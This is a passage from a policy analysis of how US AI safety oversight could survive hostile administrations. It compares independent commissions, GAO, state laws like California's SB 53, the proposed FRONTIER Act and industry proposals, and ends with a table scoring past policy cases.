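Before the ruling, the Court had already issued emergency orders letting Trump dismiss members of the labor relations, merit systems and consumer product safety boards, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounted. The firings at the FTC left two commissioners on a body designed for five, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review. Minority members who could publish dissents helped make a commission steady, and the FTC no longer has any. Its chair, Ferguson, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

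The ruling leaves three narrower options. The first is the Federal Reserve, which still has some protection. On the same day, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let the Fed's Lisa Cook argue her case before Trump fired her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). That exception would be hard to extend to AI because it seems to rest on the Fed's unusual history and its control of money.

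Congress can also still create independent bodies "to assist it with its functions" (Roberts, quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). GAO already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Congress could put a team of AI specialists there to inspect the government's tests and publish what they find. Under a 1986 ruling, though, an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the team could report that a model was dangerous but could not act on the finding.

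The remaining option is to keep the commission without protecting its members from removal. Fixed terms, public votes and quorum rules still slow a president down a little, and each firing attracts attention. But these are weak safeguards when a president can fire members as soon as they vote the wrong way. The decision rests on the federal separation of powers, so it doesn't limit how states design their own regulators.

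### Duties enforced by states and through contracts

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed SB 315. All three states acted while the president wanted less regulation. California's requirements took effect less than a year after Trump revoked Biden's order requiring reports on large training runs, and they cover models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

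State laws can survive a change in national leadership because different voters choose the people who could repeal them. They also have effects well beyond the state, since anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes to comply with California law. California will get a new governor in January 2027, but repealing SB 53 would also require a vote of the legislature. The disadvantage is that states have no access to classified information about weapons and few people who could test a model, so they depend on what companies tell them.

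The main threat to state AI laws comes from the federal government, because a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's order that December directed lawyers to challenge the state laws, though an order can't cancel them by itself. In June 2026 he was again urging Congress to override them. Anthropic asked lawmakers not to do so unless they passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

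Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three state laws has a 0.6 probability of still working in ten years, that a single federal law has a 0.8 probability, and that the laws succeed or fail independently. The probability that at least one state law still works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, which is higher than the federal law's 0.8. If the federal law leaves the state laws in place, the probability that at least one of the four still works is about 0.99.

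However, Congress could also override the states without replacing their laws, which would end all three at once. If the probability of that is 0.3, the states' figure falls to 0.7 × 0.94, or about 0.66, and the federal law is the better choice even if it replaces them. The two are equal when the probability is about 0.15. People who disagree about whether to trade state laws for a federal one may just disagree about that probability, although the content of the laws matters too, because a federal law that requires little is a poor replacement even if it survives.

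Contracts can also place a duty outside the White House. The government can require safety tests as a condition of buying a model, and the company must meet the terms for as long as the contract runs.

But federal agencies matter far less to AI companies than Medicare does to the hospitals that must report to it, and the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience. Contract terms can also remove safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products. The contract terms in his June national security memorandum leave suppliers less room for such limits.

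### The bills before Congress

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines several of these designs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with two more members from each party, building on the frontier-model part of their June draft. A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would write the rules and license private "independent verification organizations" to examine the biggest developers.

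The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the duties rise with a company's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks and must report critical safety incidents. Companies that also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also give a licensed verifier continuing access to their records.

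Several features would help the bill's duties survive a hostile administration. The under secretary must use the public comment process to change a rule, which takes time and exposes the change to lawsuits. Large developers' duty to publish a framework starts a year after the bill becomes law. State attorneys general who opt in can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so enforcement could continue even if the Justice Department stopped bringing cases. State enforcement is unusual among the designs Congress has tried for AI, and it may be the bill's best protection.

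Other features depend heavily on who is in office. The Commerce secretary appoints the under secretary without a Senate vote. No verifier can be licensed until the under secretary writes the licensing rules, and the bill allows 180 days for that. OMB took more than three years to issue AI guidance that Congress had ordered, so a similar delay under an uninterested administration could leave the top tier of duties with no one to carry them out.

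The U.S. House bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the under secretary adjust the thresholds as technology changes, but only upward. An official could therefore exempt some companies with a rule and a plausible reason, but would need a new act of Congress to cover smaller models that seemed to have become dangerous. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, so the threshold may well need to fall.

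The Commerce secretary would have the power to stop a dangerous model. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours, and the secretary may then suspend the model for 45 days, or for 90 days after a full written finding. Each renewal needs a new finding. These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the model goes back into use unless an official is willing to keep renewing the suspension.

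The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law. That objection applied to the wider package, and the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state laws that protect minors or govern how people use AI.

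Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would leave officials with much less discretion. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also reports that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

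A law like this might last a long time because it gives a hostile official very little to weaken, though it also gives a worried official very little to strengthen. Anthropic's own year in Washington shows that companies have some reason to want a judge between them and the executive branch. But Hashim noted that the judge would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model and would not be told to weigh the harm from releasing it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on state laws and said that some of the company's newer ideas were not yet ready for a bill.

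Six weeks later, Dario Amodei asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay rejects a general pause but proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. The limit on self-improvement would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Amodei wants agencies to be able to block training runs as well as releases. He also wants the federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, which differs greatly from his company's October draft.

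The evaluators would resemble the examiners whom federal regulators station inside large banks. Bank supervision has outlasted many presidents, partly because bank fees fund much of it, so it doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Parekh points out that it includes no role for government and no means of enforcement. As it stands, it would be another accord that rival companies would have to keep voluntarily.

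David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by reserving its expensive duties for companies that spend billions. But its definition of a frontier model includes later modifications, so a small firm that customizes a huge downloadable model might have to argue about whether it is covered. Safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks.

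If Sacks is right about which companies benefit from the rules, those companies would also help the rules last. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. This may be the best safeguard against capture in the current bills, because the president can't dismiss GAO's head.

None of these bills is close to passing. The FRONTIER Act was in committee in September, and any bill that has not become law expires when the new Congress begins in January 2027. The act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a Democratic majority, and Trump could veto it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected Democrats to push for a law and the White House to show little enthusiasm for it.

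### The cases compared

The table scores the drug, cyber, pandemic and AI cases on the four measures of survival. "Partly" covers long gaps as well as partial losses. A rule marked "yes" may be voluntary, as NIST's framework and CAISI's agreements are, and a new leader has little reason to repeal a voluntary rule. The state row covers only California, because New York's law has not taken effect and Illinois's is new.

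The scores don't show whether a commitment lasted because it was well designed or because its subject was easy to agree on. Both parties wanted secure networks, for example, but they never agreed on pandemics after 2020.

| Case | Design | Post exists | Rule in force | Staff and money remain | Practice continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs: ONDCP | Statutory White House office, confirmed head, budget certification, grants | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
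| Cyber: coordinators, 2001 to 2018 | President alone | No | Mostly | Only in agencies | Yes, in agencies |
| Cyber: ONCD | Statutory White House office, confirmed head | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cyber: NIST's framework | Technical body in a department, later backed by statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemics: Ebola coordinator and NSC directorate | President alone | No | No | Partly | Partly |
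| Pandemics: OPPR | Statutory White House office, unconfirmed head | In name | Yes | No | Little sign |
| Pandemics: hospital reporting | Condition of federal payment | Yes | Yes, after a six-month gap | Yes | Yes, after the gap |
| AI: White House coordinators since 2025 | President alone | In changing forms | Yes, mostly voluntary | Partly | Unclear |
| AI: OMB's rules for agencies | Statutory duty on a permanent office | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Delayed by a year |
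| AI: CAISI | Technical body in a department, no statute | Yes | Yes, voluntary | Partly | Unclear |
| AI: California's SB 53 | State law | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Too early to judge |
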